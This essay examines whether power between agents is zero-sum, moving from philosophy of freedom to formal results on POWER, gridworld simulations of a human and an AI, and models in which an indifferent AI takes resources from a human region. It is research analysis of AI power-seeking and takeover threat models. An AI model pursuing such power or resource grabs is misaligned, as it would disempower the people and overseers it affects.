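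Suppose the restaurant now lets Nadia choose the topping for the left half of the pizza and Tom for the right half. There are nine possible pizzas, since each half can have mushrooms, olives or nothing. Nadia can force mushrooms on the left and Tom can force olives on the right, whatever the other does. The proof no longer rules this out, because a single pizza can satisfy both. If the restaurant offered Nadia ten more toppings for her half, Tom would still have the same three choices for his.

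Each diner can now guarantee a topping they like, which neither could do under the old rule. But each has also lost the power to keep mushrooms off the whole pizza. That loss would matter to Tom if he had a mushroom allergy, because he would want a pizza with no mushrooms anywhere, and Nadia can now prevent that on her own.

So whether the two halves are separate depends on how we describe the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no level of description is right or wrong in advance, and that the choice depends on what one wants to study. To judge whether one agent's power limits another's, we have to include whatever either of them cares about in the description. If Tom is allergic, "Nadia controls the left half and Tom the right" is still accurate, but it leaves out something he cares about.

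### The locked room

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about freedom. G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key. Anyone can pick up the key and leave, but the door lets only one person out and then stays shut. Nobody leaves. Cohen thought that each of the ten is free to leave but that they are collectively unfree, because each has this freedom only while the others don't use theirs. Defenders of capitalism sometimes argue that workers are free because any of them can rise out of the working class. Cohen replied that even if each of them can, they can't all do it.

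*Does collective unfreedom matter?* compares Cohen's room with one where everybody can leave in turn. If we assume that the others stay put, each of the ten people is free to leave in either room, so the individual freedoms add up to ten in both. Yet people in the second room are plainly freer. The article considers two ways to explain this while still treating a group's freedom as the sum of its members' freedom.

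One option is to count a freedom only if everyone can exercise it together. Philosophers call such freedoms **compossible**. Nobody in Cohen's room has a compossible freedom to leave, while all ten people in the other room do. A weaker version would count a freedom if some smaller number of people could exercise it together.

The article prefers an explanation from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a free person has options that don't depend on other people's goodwill. A slave with a kind master may be able to do many things, but only because the master allows it. Pettit says that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices and the other doesn't control that ability. This is narrower than domination as Bales uses the word, because it depends on control rather than on legitimacy more broadly. In Cohen's room, any of the other nine can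 shut you in forever, so they dominate you even if they never touch the key. You have some control, since you could leave first. But that would imprison the other nine, and the article argues that such a morally objectionable safeguard gives you little real control.

These accounts agree on what could happen in the room. Any one of the ten people could leave tonight if the others did nothing, but at most one will ever get out. The proof about incompatible results also shows that at most one of the ten can force their own exit, perhaps someone close enough to the key to reach it before everybody else. The statement "everyone here can leave" is true, but it would badly mislead a rescuer who wanted to know how many people would still need help.

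### Is the amount of liberty fixed?

By Hillel Steiner's reasoning, at most one of the ten was free to leave, whereas Cohen thought they all were. In *An Essay on Rights*, Steiner says that a person is unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible. He also argues that two people can never both be free to do the same particular thing at the same time. Boris Becker and John McEnroe, he says, were both free to compete for the Wimbledon title in 1990, but not both free to win it.

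Steiner drew from this a "Law of Conservation of Liberty", according to which the total amount of individual liberty cannot change. *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* (1996) illustrates the idea with home brewing. Suppose we all become free to brew beer and keep it in our refrigerators. Each bottle I put in mine makes me free to fetch it but makes my neighbour unfree to fetch it, because I won't let him, so the total stays the same.

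We could get a fixed total by measuring each person's liberty as the share of all the bottles that they are free to drink. If I have seven bottles and my neighbour has three, our shares are 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. If I brew seven more and he brews three more, the shares stay the same, although we can both drink twice as much. The total is always 1 because of how we count, as with the Shapley–Shubik index, so it can't show that one person can do more only if another can do less.

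Steiner's theory of rights does use the law. If the total amount of liberty can't increase, nobody can justify taking away some people's liberty by claiming that it will make everyone freer overall, so the only question left is how to distribute liberty.

*Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights* challenges the premise that two people can't have the same freedom. In a match between Becker and McEnroe, each would be free to concede, even if they couldn't both concede. Steiner could perhaps answer that the two concessions are different acts. That answer is harder to give for the review's other example, in which I am free, in a natural sense, to take a bus seat because nobody else *will* take it, even though somebody else *could*. The review grants that this isn't Steiner's sense of freedom. For him, people's freedoms must be compossible (jointly exercisable) from the start.

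Much therefore depends on whether we count what other people would actually do. Kramer (2003), in *On the Counterfactual Dimension of Negative Liberty*, argues that we must. A person can be free to do something they never try, so to know whether they were free, we need to know how others would have reacted if they had tried. A person's freedom thus depends as much on what others are disposed to do as on what they do.

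Under Kramer's principle, the total number of freedoms to sit in a single empty bus seat can change. Suppose two passengers would each step aside for the other. Either could sit down if they tried, so both are free to sit and the total is two. If one of them becomes willing to push ahead, the polite passenger loses the freedom to sit, and the pushy one gains nothing because he was already free to sit. The total falls to one. If the other passenger also became pushy and they blocked each other in the aisle, the total would fall to zero, and each would have lost a power because of the other without any transfer of power between them.

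### Powers that last only while nobody uses them

Judging an agent's power by what others would actually do gives sensible answers in many ordinary cases, such as the commuter's. But it can lead us to treat a power as secure when it lasts only as long as no other agent uses their own.

Suppose you are one of the ten people in Cohen's room, and each of the other nine has a 5 percent chance of deciding to leave on any given night, independently of the rest. You are free to leave this evening. The chance that you will still be free to leave tomorrow is 0.95 to the ninth power, or about 63 percent, and in a week it is about 4 percent. In a fire, your chance of remaining free to leave would be far lower, because people's decisions would no longer be independent and everyone would run for the key at once.

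A power like this can also give people a new reason to act against each other. Suppose you would much prefer not to trap anyone. Waking up tomorrow with the door still usable is worth 10 to you, leaving tonight is worth only 6 because of the people you would trap, and waking up trapped is worth 0. If you think each of the others has a 5 percent chance of leaving tonight, waiting has an expected utility of about 6.3, so you wait. If you think the chance is 6 percent each, waiting is worth about 5.7, so you take the key, even though you care about the others as much as before.

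We can test whether such a power is secure by asking what each agent could still do if all the others used their power at the same time. In the restaurant with separate halves, Nadia and Tom could both still have the toppings they chose. In Cohen's room, nine of the ten people would find the door shut. If one of the meek friends insisted on ham and another on anchovies, at least one of them wouldn't get their choice, because each friend's absolute power depended on the others having no opinion.

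## Whether the agents' power adds up to a fixed total

Nadia's power over the pizza depended on what Tom would do, so adding their powers together requires specifying how each of them behaves. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner (2021) fixed every player's strategy and then measured how well each player could do against the others. They proved that in a constant-sum game, the resulting figures add up to the constant only when everybody is playing well, and otherwise add up to more.

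### Power averaged over goals

Turner had already defined POWER for a single agent, using capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word. It is the best reward the agent can expect, averaged over the goals it might have. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want to go to the coast or the mountains, and getting there is worth 1. With a car she can reach either, so her POWER is 1. With only a bus ticket to the coast, it is 0.5.

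Stavrianos and Turner extended this to several agents using a Bayesian game, which works as follows:

1. Chance gives each player a **type**. Here the type settles what the player wants. Everybody knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only their own.
2. The players choose their actions independently, without seeing each other's choices.
3. Each player receives a reward that depends on the actions and the types.

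A player's strategy assigns an action, or a random mix of actions, to each type the player might turn out to have. Write σ for the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ for everyone's except player i's. Let f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) be the reward that player i can expect from action aᵢ if i's type is tᵢ and the others follow their strategies. Then

POWER(i, σ) = the average, over i's possible types tᵢ, of the highest f(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) that any action aᵢ achieves

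In the pizza example, a topping is added only if both diners ask for it. Nadia is now equally likely to be a mushroom lover or an olive lover. Her favourite topping is worth 10 to her, the other topping 6 and a plain pizza 2. If Tom always asks for olives, she can get 6 as a mushroom lover and 10 as an olive lover, so her POWER is the average, 8. If Tom never asks for a topping, her POWER is 2. If they always have the same favourite and Tom always asks for it, her POWER is 10.

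Nadia's own strategy isn't part of this calculation, because her POWER is what she could get by choosing well, whether or not she does. Only Tom's behaviour and the rules can change it.

Turner had first tried to define a player's power as what it could enforce against the others' best efforts, much like effectivity, but decided that this wasn't quite right. The definition he and Stavrianos settled on avoids that extreme pessimism, but it requires finding out what the other players will actually do, as the researcher Adam Shimi remarked in the discussion under the post.

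### The theorem and its proof

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. The theorem is that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a Bayesian game, that means each player's strategy is a best response to the others' for every type the player might have.

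1. Take one player with one type. The player's best action earns at least as much, on average, as whatever the player's strategy actually does, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it.
2. This holds for every type, so the player's POWER is at least the reward the player actually expects.
3. Adding up over the players, total POWER is at least the total of the rewards they actually expect.
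4. The rewards always add up to c, so the expected rewards do too. Total POWER is therefore at least c.
5. The two totals are equal only if no player has a gap between the best and the actual. Then everybody is already playing a best response, which is a Nash equilibrium. In any other case at least one player has a gap, and the total is above c.

The proof also shows that total POWER exceeds c by exactly the sum of what each player could gain by changing only their own strategy. If Ben is missing out on 3 units of reward by playing badly, his POWER still includes them. But in a constant-sum game somebody else is already receiving those 3 units, so they count towards that player's POWER as well. Stavrianos and Turner call this double-counting.

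Their example is a chess game between two beginners. Only one can win, but both have the POWER to win, because each plays so badly that the other could win easily by playing perfectly. When both players are perfect, at most one has the POWER to win.

### Matching pennies again

The theorem is easy to check in matching pennies. Alice again wants a match, but this time the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so c is 0. Each player has only one type, so there is no averaging over goals.

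| Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads 75% of the time | Heads 50% of the time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads 50% of the time | Heads 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both always call heads, Alice wins every time. Her POWER is 1, because she can do no better. Bob loses every time, but his POWER is also 1, because he could win every time by calling tails.

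In the second row, Bob calls evenly, so Alice can't get better than an even chance, and her POWER is 0. Bob could call tails every time, winning 75 percent of the games and losing 25 percent, for an expected payoff of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the last row, which is the Nash equilibrium, neither player can exploit the other, and the total drops to the constant.

Better play can lower the total because each player loses the chance to profit from the others' mistakes. But not every improvement lowers it, since the theorem guarantees only that the total is lowest at equilibrium. Stavrianos said in the discussion that improving your own actions leaves your POWER unchanged, which is always true, and lowers your opponents', which is not always true. Suppose Alice calls evenly while Bob calls heads 60 percent of the time. Her POWER is 0.2 and his is 0. If she switches to her best response, heads every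 time, her expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.2. But Bob could then beat her every time by switching to tails, so his POWER rises to 1 and the total rises from 0.2 to 1.2.

In a two-player constant-sum game, every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff, so neither player's POWER can change while both play perfectly and the rules stay the same. Under perfect play, one player can gain POWER from the other only if the game changes. For example, if Bob gets to hear Alice's call first, her equilibrium POWER falls from 0 to −1 and his rises from 0 to 1.

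### When the players share a payoff

In a common-payoff version of the game, Alice and Bob both get 1 if their calls match and both get −1 if they don't. If both always call heads, each has the maximum POWER of 1 and the total is 2, as in the first row of the table. But here these strategies are a Nash equilibrium, so the total won't fall as the players get better.

At the equilibrium that is best for everyone, players with identical rewards have a total POWER equal to the sum of the most that each could have. Stavrianos suspected that this was true whenever players have identical rewards, but it can fail at other equilibria. If Alice and Bob both toss coins, neither can improve matters alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but each has a POWER of 0. They want exactly the same thing but have failed to coordinate.

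Agents can all have full POWER and still be vulnerable to one another. While both call heads, Bob can lower Alice's score by 2 points by switching to tails, and she can do the same to him. Li and Dennis (2023) warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that teams of programs trained only to maximise a shared reward can come to rely so heavily on one member that its failure ruins the result for everybody.

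### Is the theorem obvious?

Shimi was "a bit underwhelmed". He thought the theorem just restated in formal notation what everyone already knew, that the better you play a constant-sum game, the less able the other players are to get what they want.

Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER to be constant in a constant-sum game however well or badly people played, and he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He also valued having a proof that used the same measure as his earlier results on single agents. He had long had the intuition that if people's goals conflict, one person's gain in power must eventually be another's loss, and now he could prove a version of it.

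This partly persuaded Shimi. When he reread the proof, he realised he had been thinking of POWER as whether a player will win, when it measures how well a player could do if everyone else's behaviour stayed fixed. He became "a bit more excited" about the definition, though he still thought a single theorem needed a better explanation of why it mattered.

Shimi's objection is strongest for the equilibrium case. Stavrianos, in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021), points out that a player's POWER at a Nash equilibrium is the player's expected payoff. So the claim that POWER adds up to c at equilibrium just restates that the payoffs add up to c, which is how we defined the game. The theorem adds something new in the non-equilibrium case, which surprised Turner. Even when the payoffs add up to a fixed total, the players' POWER usually doesn't.

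Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, disliked that the measure gives a group more POWER the worse its members play, even though the players in a zero-sum game are no better off overall. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner objected that this would force a fixed sum onto something that doesn't have one, which "seems misleading". Turner was right, because shares always add up to 1, as Shapley–Shubik scores do, so they could never show whether power is scarce. But Kokotajlo's discomfort is reasonable too. Bob's POWER of 1 when he always calls heads reflects a real opportunity, but he was losing every game anyway, so it would be strange to tell him that he lost something when Alice stopped being predictable.

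### Between total opposition and total agreement

Stavrianos and Turner wanted a general principle that covered more than the two extremes. They proposed that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, and called this power-scarcity. When a reader asked whether it holds in games that aren't constant-sum, Stavrianos answered that this was a conjecture.

In the middle ground, agents can reduce each other's POWER without gaining any themselves, as the smear campaign shows. While both candidates run clean campaigns, each gets 5 and could get 6 by smearing, so each has a POWER of 6. If the incumbent starts smearing, the challenger's POWER drops to 2, because 2 is now the best the challenger can do. The incumbent's POWER stays at 6. Once the challenger smears too, the incumbent's POWER also drops to 2. The total has then fallen from 12 to 8 to 4.

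Stating a general law would first require a numerical measure of how far the players' goals agree. Turner posed finding such a measure as an open problem in *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, and the proposed measures differ considerably.

The simplest measure is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all possible results. It is −1 in matching pennies, 1 when the players share a payoff, and about −0.65 in the election. But it weights every cell of the table equally, including cells that no sensible player would ever reach. It also gives both players the same score, even if one is generous and the other exploits that generosity.

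In June 2021 Stavrianos tried comparing the most that the players could get between them with the total they would get if each could have their own favourite result at the same time. In the election the first total is 5 + 5 = 10 and the second is 6 + 6 = 12, a gap of 2. With a common payoff the gap is always 0. In matching pennies it is also 2, even though both candidates would prefer a clean race and no result is better for both penny players. Doubling the penny payoffs would double the gap without changing the game. Stavrianos knew that the figures depended on arbitrary payoff sizes, and that one wonderful but unlikely result, like winning the lottery, could outweigh all the others. He listed the link to power-scarcity among the questions he still couldn't answer.

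Vanessa Kosoy's proposal starts from what a player does. To score Bob's alignment with Alice, fix her strategy and find the best and the worst that Bob could do for her. His score is how far up that range he leaves her:

alignment of Bob with Alice = (what Alice gets − the worst Bob could leave her) / (the best Bob could leave her − the worst)

If the incumbent smears, the challenger can stay clean, which leaves the incumbent with 6 and earns the challenger a score of 1, or smear, which leaves the incumbent with 2 and earns a score of 0. Turner thought this scoring solved his problem, barring unforeseen complications. Another commenter objected that the score applies to a single action, whereas Turner had asked about the players. Someone who loses at matching pennies on purpose gets a perfect score, even though the game is one of pure opposition. Turner agreed that this follows and thought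 it was correct.

Kosoy's formula also fails at the equilibrium of matching pennies. When Alice chooses heads and tails with equal probability, nothing Bob does affects her expected payoff, so his score is 0 divided by 0. Turner suggested counting such cases as 1, since Bob can't act against her, but this would score the standard example of total opposition as perfect alignment. Kosoy instead proposed letting Bob choose after seeing Alice's strategy.

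Later work has mostly gone back to comparing preferences. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) treats agents' alignment as the similarity of their preferences. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) scores whole groups based on who is in the group, which problem they face and how strongly their weighted preferences conflict. A general law could build on measures like these, but it would also need a proof that POWER becomes scarcer as measured misalignment increases. The election suggests that proving this won't be simple, since POWER there can fall for one player without rising for the other.

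### A human and an AI on a grid

An agent can't seek POWER in a one-shot game, because nothing a player does in it changes that player's own POWER. To seek POWER, agents must be able to move from one situation to another. In October 2022 Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, published early results from simulations of very small worlds where agents can do this.

Agent H, representing a human, and agent A, representing a powerful AI, move around a grid. On every turn, each agent steps to a neighbouring square or stays put. Every pair of positions, such as H in a corner and A in the centre, has a reward for each agent, which Harris drew at random between 0 and 1. One full set of these rewards counts as one goal.

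Harris set the correlation between the two agents' goals anywhere from 0, where the goals were independent, to 1, where they were identical. For a value in between, such as 0.3, he drew identical goals 30 percent of the time and independent goals the rest of the time.

H learned first. For each of its goals, it found the best way to behave while A moved at random. Harris then froze H's behaviour and let A find its own best behaviour against it, to represent an AI that learns so fast that people seem to stand still. An agent's POWER is the future reward it can expect from a given pair of positions, averaged over the goals. For A, this is the best it can do. For H, it is only the reward its frozen behaviour gets in a world that A has since changed, so H's figure isn't quite POWER as the theorem defines it, where every player may switch to a best response.

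The first grid was three squares by three, which gave 81 pairs of positions for the two agents. With identical goals, the agents had the same POWER at every pair because they always received the same rewards. With independent goals, the correlation between H's POWER and A's across the 81 pairs was about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it stood in the centre, where it could reach the most squares, and A stood in a corner. Harris uses the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" for this pattern, in which positions that are useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated. The correlation between their POWER rose to zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

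That result is striking because the agents on this grid couldn't get in each other's way and could even share a square. It arises because Harris assigned rewards to pairs of positions. As Harris and Suo (2022) note in *Instrumental convergence*, H therefore faces a completely different set of rewards each time A moves.

A much simpler case shows how this can produce a negative correlation. Suppose the agents look only one step ahead, every reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and H has two possible moves. If A has to stay where it is, H picks the better of two rewards and gets 1 three times out of four, so its expected reward is 0.75. If A also has two moves, each of H's moves could lead to either of two rewards, depending on where A goes. H can only pick the move with the better average, so its expected reward falls to about 0.69. H's behaviour is frozen, so A knows what H will do, and A's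 expected reward rises from 0.5 with one move to 0.75 with two.

The extra move helped A and hurt H, although A took nothing from H. It made A's position harder to predict, and H's reward depended on that position. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, H's POWER would have been the same wherever A stood, and the correlation across the 81 pairs would have been exactly zero. In these simulations, agents with "independent goals" still care about each other's positions, but their preferences about them are unrelated.

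Harris and Suo then moved to a maze with 31 open squares and varied how far ahead the agents planned and whether they could share a square. Each turn of delay cut a reward's value by 90 percent for a short-sighted agent and by 1 percent for a far-sighted one, so a far-sighted agent still valued a reward 69 turns away at half. The agents' goals were independent throughout. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER.

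| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could pass through each other, the far-sighted pair's POWER was less negatively correlated than the short-sighted pair's, so a longer horizon didn't by itself increase the conflict between agents. Harris had seen a hint of the opposite in earlier runs with one agent. The further ahead that agent planned, the more its POWER concentrated in a few central squares, which suggested that far-sighted agents might compete for them.

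Physical interaction had opposite effects on the two pairs. Short-sighted agents that couldn't share a square both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, since each blocked one of the other's moves. This gave them a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation became less negative. When the agents were far-sighted, A had its highest POWER when H was inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and A was two steps from being able to block the way out. H had very little POWER there. This effect appeared rather suddenly as the agents became more far-sighted, which surprised Harris and Suo.

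In the simulations, the corridor comes closest to giving one agent a reason to aim at another's loss, since A's advantage is that it can pin H down. But A valued having the option, not using it. Harris noted in reply to a reader that actually blocking the corridor would also use up A's own freedom to move, and that A preferred to keep its options open.

Harris and Suo call their conclusions anecdotal because they report a handful of examples from hundreds of runs and haven't studied the effect systematically. Their rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they expect real rewards to be rarer and more uneven. In early tests, the results also depended heavily on how A behaved while H was learning, and they only had A wander at random. H never adapts to A, which might be a fair model of people facing a vastly faster machine but is a poor model of two firms or two states. Each agent also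 knows everything relevant about its surroundings. When a reader asked whether two agents with identical goals might still arm themselves against each other because neither could be sure of the other, Harris answered that the model offered little insight into that.

A correlation taken over a whole grid can also hide conflicts. As Harris pointed out, two friends building together in Minecraft may usually benefit from the same situations, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't mine that block.

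Harris later released the software, POWERplay, as an open-source tool so that others could repeat and extend the experiments. Researchers have since run further grid-world tests with a different measure, empowerment, as in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Turner has become wary of one assumption behind all this work. In a note added to the copy of the 2021 post on his own site, he warns that the post treats a reward function as if it were an agent's goal. He now thinks this is a mistake about trained AI systems, because training rewards shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goals. The theorem still holds if "reward" simply means what a player wants, but the warning undermines inferring a system's goals from its training rewards.

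### Assuming the answer

When an analyst models a situation as a constant-sum game, POWER adds up to a fixed total at equilibrium because of that modeling choice, so it's a mistake to report the total as evidence that power is scarce. Suppose an analyst describes two AI companies as competing for 100 customers and sets each company's payoff equal to its number of customers. Their POWER adds up to 100 at any equilibrium because the analyst chose payoffs that always add up to 100. As with the single seat in the election, a fixed number of customers doesn't rule out results that both companies would prefer.

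One such result can be enough to remove the fixed total. If Alice and Bob can call "truce" as well as heads or tails in the zero-sum version of matching pennies, each gets 0.5 when both call truce, and both get 0 when only one does. Calling heads and tails with equal probability is still an equilibrium, with a total POWER of 0. Both calling truce is another equilibrium, with a total of 1. Both agents gain POWER when they move from the first equilibrium to the second.

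Assuming a constant sum also defeats most of the purpose of averaging over goals. POWER is relevant to instrumental convergence because it covers many goals an agent might have. Suppose Alice's reward depends on her type and the actions, Bob's depends on his type and the actions, and any pair of types can occur. If their rewards must always add up to c, then changing Alice's type while keeping Bob's type and the actions fixed can't change her reward, because Bob's reward stays the same. So every type of Alice must want the same things. Her goals can vary only if Bob's vary with them, so that he always wants the opposite of what she wants.

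That describes a chess opponent fairly well, but it would rarely describe two agents whose goals arose separately. Anyone who applies the theorem to such agents therefore has to explain first why one would want the opposite of whatever the other wants.

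## Whether the agents need the same resources

Two agents with unrelated goals can still be rivals if together they need more of a resource than there is. Suppose a baker and a glass-blower share a gas main that supplies 10 units an hour, and neither cares what the other makes. If each needs 4 units, there is enough for both. If each needs 7, one can run at full heat only when the other turns down, so each would be better off if the other had less gas.

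Agents with the same goal can be rivals too. In Turner's example, two agents each get a reward for drinking coffee. They would describe their goals in the same words, but each wants the coffee for itself. They would be allies only if each wanted coffee to be drunk and didn't mind who drank it.

### Means that run out and means that spread

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Land, energy and computing hardware are mostly rival. A field planted with wheat can't also grow barley, fuel burns only once, and a processor fully occupied with one program can't run another. People can share such things while there is spare capacity, so the owner of a processor that sits idle at night loses little by lending it out then.

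Knowledge and techniques can spread without running out. If Ana teaches Ben to graft apple trees, she can still graft them herself. But she may want to keep a technique secret if it is useful to her mainly because others lack it, such as a way to read a competitor's coded messages. If she shared it, she would lose her advantage, even though she would know as much as before.

Rank and market share are relative. If every firm in a trade doubles its sales, each firm's share stays the same. However many houses a town builds, only one can be the tallest. So an agent that wants rank for its own sake will have rivals as long as there are other agents to outrank, even if everything else becomes plentiful.

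How an agent acquires a resource also matters. Bales contrasts someone who develops a new mining technology, which can leave both the developer and other people with more metal, with a thief, who gains only what the victim loses. He adds that people can lose out even without theft if only a limited stock is easy to get. Suppose a hill has 50 tonnes of ore near the surface, which costs £1 a tonne to dig, and plenty of deep ore at £5 a tonne. If one company takes all the surface ore, the next can still mine but pays five times as much per tonne. A new technique would undo this loss if it made deep ore cheap, but would bring the loss on sooner if it only made surface digging faster.

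### A world divided into regions

Some critics of the argument about AI and power have suggested that a very capable system would simply leave people alone, because there are so many resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test this:

1. The world consists of separate regions, each in some state. People live in one of them.
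2. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each. An action can use up resources, produce them, or both.
3. What happens in a region depends only on its state and on what the agent does there. Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources.
4. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, adds these up, and picks the strategy with the highest total.

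An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra, as a solar panel eventually returns more energy than it took to make. A "free lunch" needs no resources to start.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to the people's region and can get a cheap lunch there using only resources it would otherwise leave idle. Taking the lunch doesn't lower its score, so at least one of its best strategies does so. If the extra resources would also let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them, then *all* of its best strategies take something from the people's region. This is because a strategy that takes nothing scores the same in that region as any other strategy, but scores less elsewhere than the agent could with the extra resources.

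The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and worst states the region could be in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means spent. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but may value them more in some regions than in others.

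Suppose there are two regions of four bits each. The agent's favourite region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. The people's region starts as 1010, which is how they like it. The table shows the agent's best strategy for three values of a 1 in the people's region.

| Value of a 1 in the people's region | Favourite region ends as | People's region ends as | Agent's score | Score if it had left the people's region alone |
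| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 111X | 1X1X | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1XXX | 1111 | 9 | 6 |

In the first row, the agent is indifferent and burns everything the people have. The theorem about agents that care a little guarantees that the agent takes something if a 1 in the people's region is worth less than 0.5. The middle row shows that it may also take something above that level, since it burns the two 0s there. In the last row, it spends its favourite region's bits on the people's region, but the people still don't end up with 1010.

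### What the model assumes about cost and resistance

The agent is the only one in the model that makes choices, so nobody else can choose to resist. Any resistance from people has to be part of the rule that determines what each action leads to, and the agent has to be able to predict it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this limit and suggest that a better model would include other agents of similar power competing for the same resources.

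Resistance can change the result completely. If breaking into the people's region took one unit of energy for every bit burned there, the agent would gain no energy overall, and an indifferent agent would have no reason to do it. So the theorems only show what follows if taking from people gives the agent a net gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a sufficiently powerful system on Earth would gain more resources by stripping the planet than it would use up doing so. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it stores about another 100 million. They also argue that abundant resources elsewhere would not protect the Earth, because an agent that can mine the asteroids still has a reason to strip the Earth as well, unless that would use more than it yields. This is right for an agent that can always use more,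 but not for one that already has enough, because the theorem requires the extra resources to make some difference to the agent's goal. The model also allows for trade, but only while trade brings the agent more than taking would.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is unimpressed by the result about indifferent agents. He writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Instrumental convergence is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people. He thinks the model shows only that agents who care about people will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as most decision-makers do and often should. Showing that they would move enough to disempower humanity permanently would take a separate argument.

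He also points out that somebody has to choose how much the agent values each region. Designers could give the people's region a high value, and resources would then flow into it, but this helps the people only if the agent values the same things about the region as they do. In the last row of the table, the agent values the people's region twice as much as its favourite one, and the people still lose the pattern they wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the agent would value the same things as the people, because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad is right that their theorems don't support this claim, since the model takes the agent's values as given.

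### Rivals who haven't met yet

Turner made a broader claim, the catastrophic convergence conjecture, that the best way to pursue an unaligned goal tends to cause a catastrophe because of the incentive to seek power. A goal is unaligned if the best way to pursue it would not do what people want. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want.

The conjecture allows for exceptions. A goal that an agent serves best by doing nothing might be unaligned but harmless. An agent that wanted to hurt people for its own satisfaction would be dangerous even if it did not seek power. Turner also meant the conjecture to apply only to a single capable system acting in the real world, or in some other complex world with several agents, so a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is not a counterexample.

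He pictures two robots on opposite sides of a planet, each gathering power for its own purposes. They don't hate each other, and for a while they don't meet. Past a certain point, though, neither can gain much more power without reducing the other's. Suppose the planet has 1,000 mines, and each robot starts with one and doubles its holdings every year. After eight years, each has 256 mines, and nearly half of all the mines are still free. If both try to double again in the ninth year, they will need 1,024 mines between them, which is more than the planet has.

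Turner later described a world in which people and an AI system never compete for resources. After people give the system a goal, they and the system live in separate halves of the universe, and nothing in one half can affect the other. The system's utility is the sum of what it gets from each half. If the people's half will be worth 3 to the system, then the system's choice between 5 and 8 in its own half is a choice between totals of 8 and 11. The system can't change the 3, so it has no reason to seek power over the people or to harm them.

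This assumes that the system considers only what its actions cause. Under some other theories of rational choice, it might commit to making its own half dreadful by human standards unless people arranged their half to suit it. Turner set that possibility aside.

The system in the separate half could still have a terrible goal and fill its half with things nobody values, but it would have no reason to take power from people. The case refutes an argument Turner says he sometimes comes across, that people will get hurt if a clever AI system with different goals exists. That argument omits the premise that the system and the people can reach the same resources. The case doesn't refute the conjecture, which is about agents that share a world.

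The robots' first eight years resemble life in the divided universe, except that a robot that foresaw the ninth year would have a reason to weaken the other while it was still small.

### Goals with a ceiling and goals without one

Whether two agents run short of resources depends on how much each wants. Bales distinguishes narrowly scoped goals from broadly scoped ones, which apply over long periods and large scales. A stock-trading program with a narrow goal might aim to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. One with a broad goal might aim to make as much money as possible, at any time and by any means.

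Suppose two agents share a supply of 100 units of energy a day. One needs 30, the other needs 40, and neither has any use for more. Together they use only 70, so neither would gain anything if the other disappeared.

If the second agent instead always wants more, it can take 70 of the 100 units without touching the first agent's 30, but it will then want those too. Doubling the supply to 200 only postpones the conflict, because the second agent would take 170 and still want the last 30. The first agent still needs only 30 units, but it now has a reason to limit the second agent's power to protect its share.

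Some goals that seem narrow still give an agent reason to keep acquiring resources. Suppose an agent needs only 30 units but wants to be as certain as possible of having them, and each extra unit in reserve cuts the remaining risk of a shortage by a tenth. The risk never reaches zero, so the agent always has a use for another unit. For this reason, Bales counts a goal as narrow only if the agent doesn't care about minuscule improvements in its chance of success.

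Even modest agents can use up a supply if there are enough of them. Three agents that need 30 units each can live on 100, but four would need 120. Bales compares this to locusts stripping an area of its vegetation. He also mentions that if seizing control were easy enough, several systems with narrow goals might agree to seize it together and use it to serve all their goals. He thinks this relies on strong assumptions.

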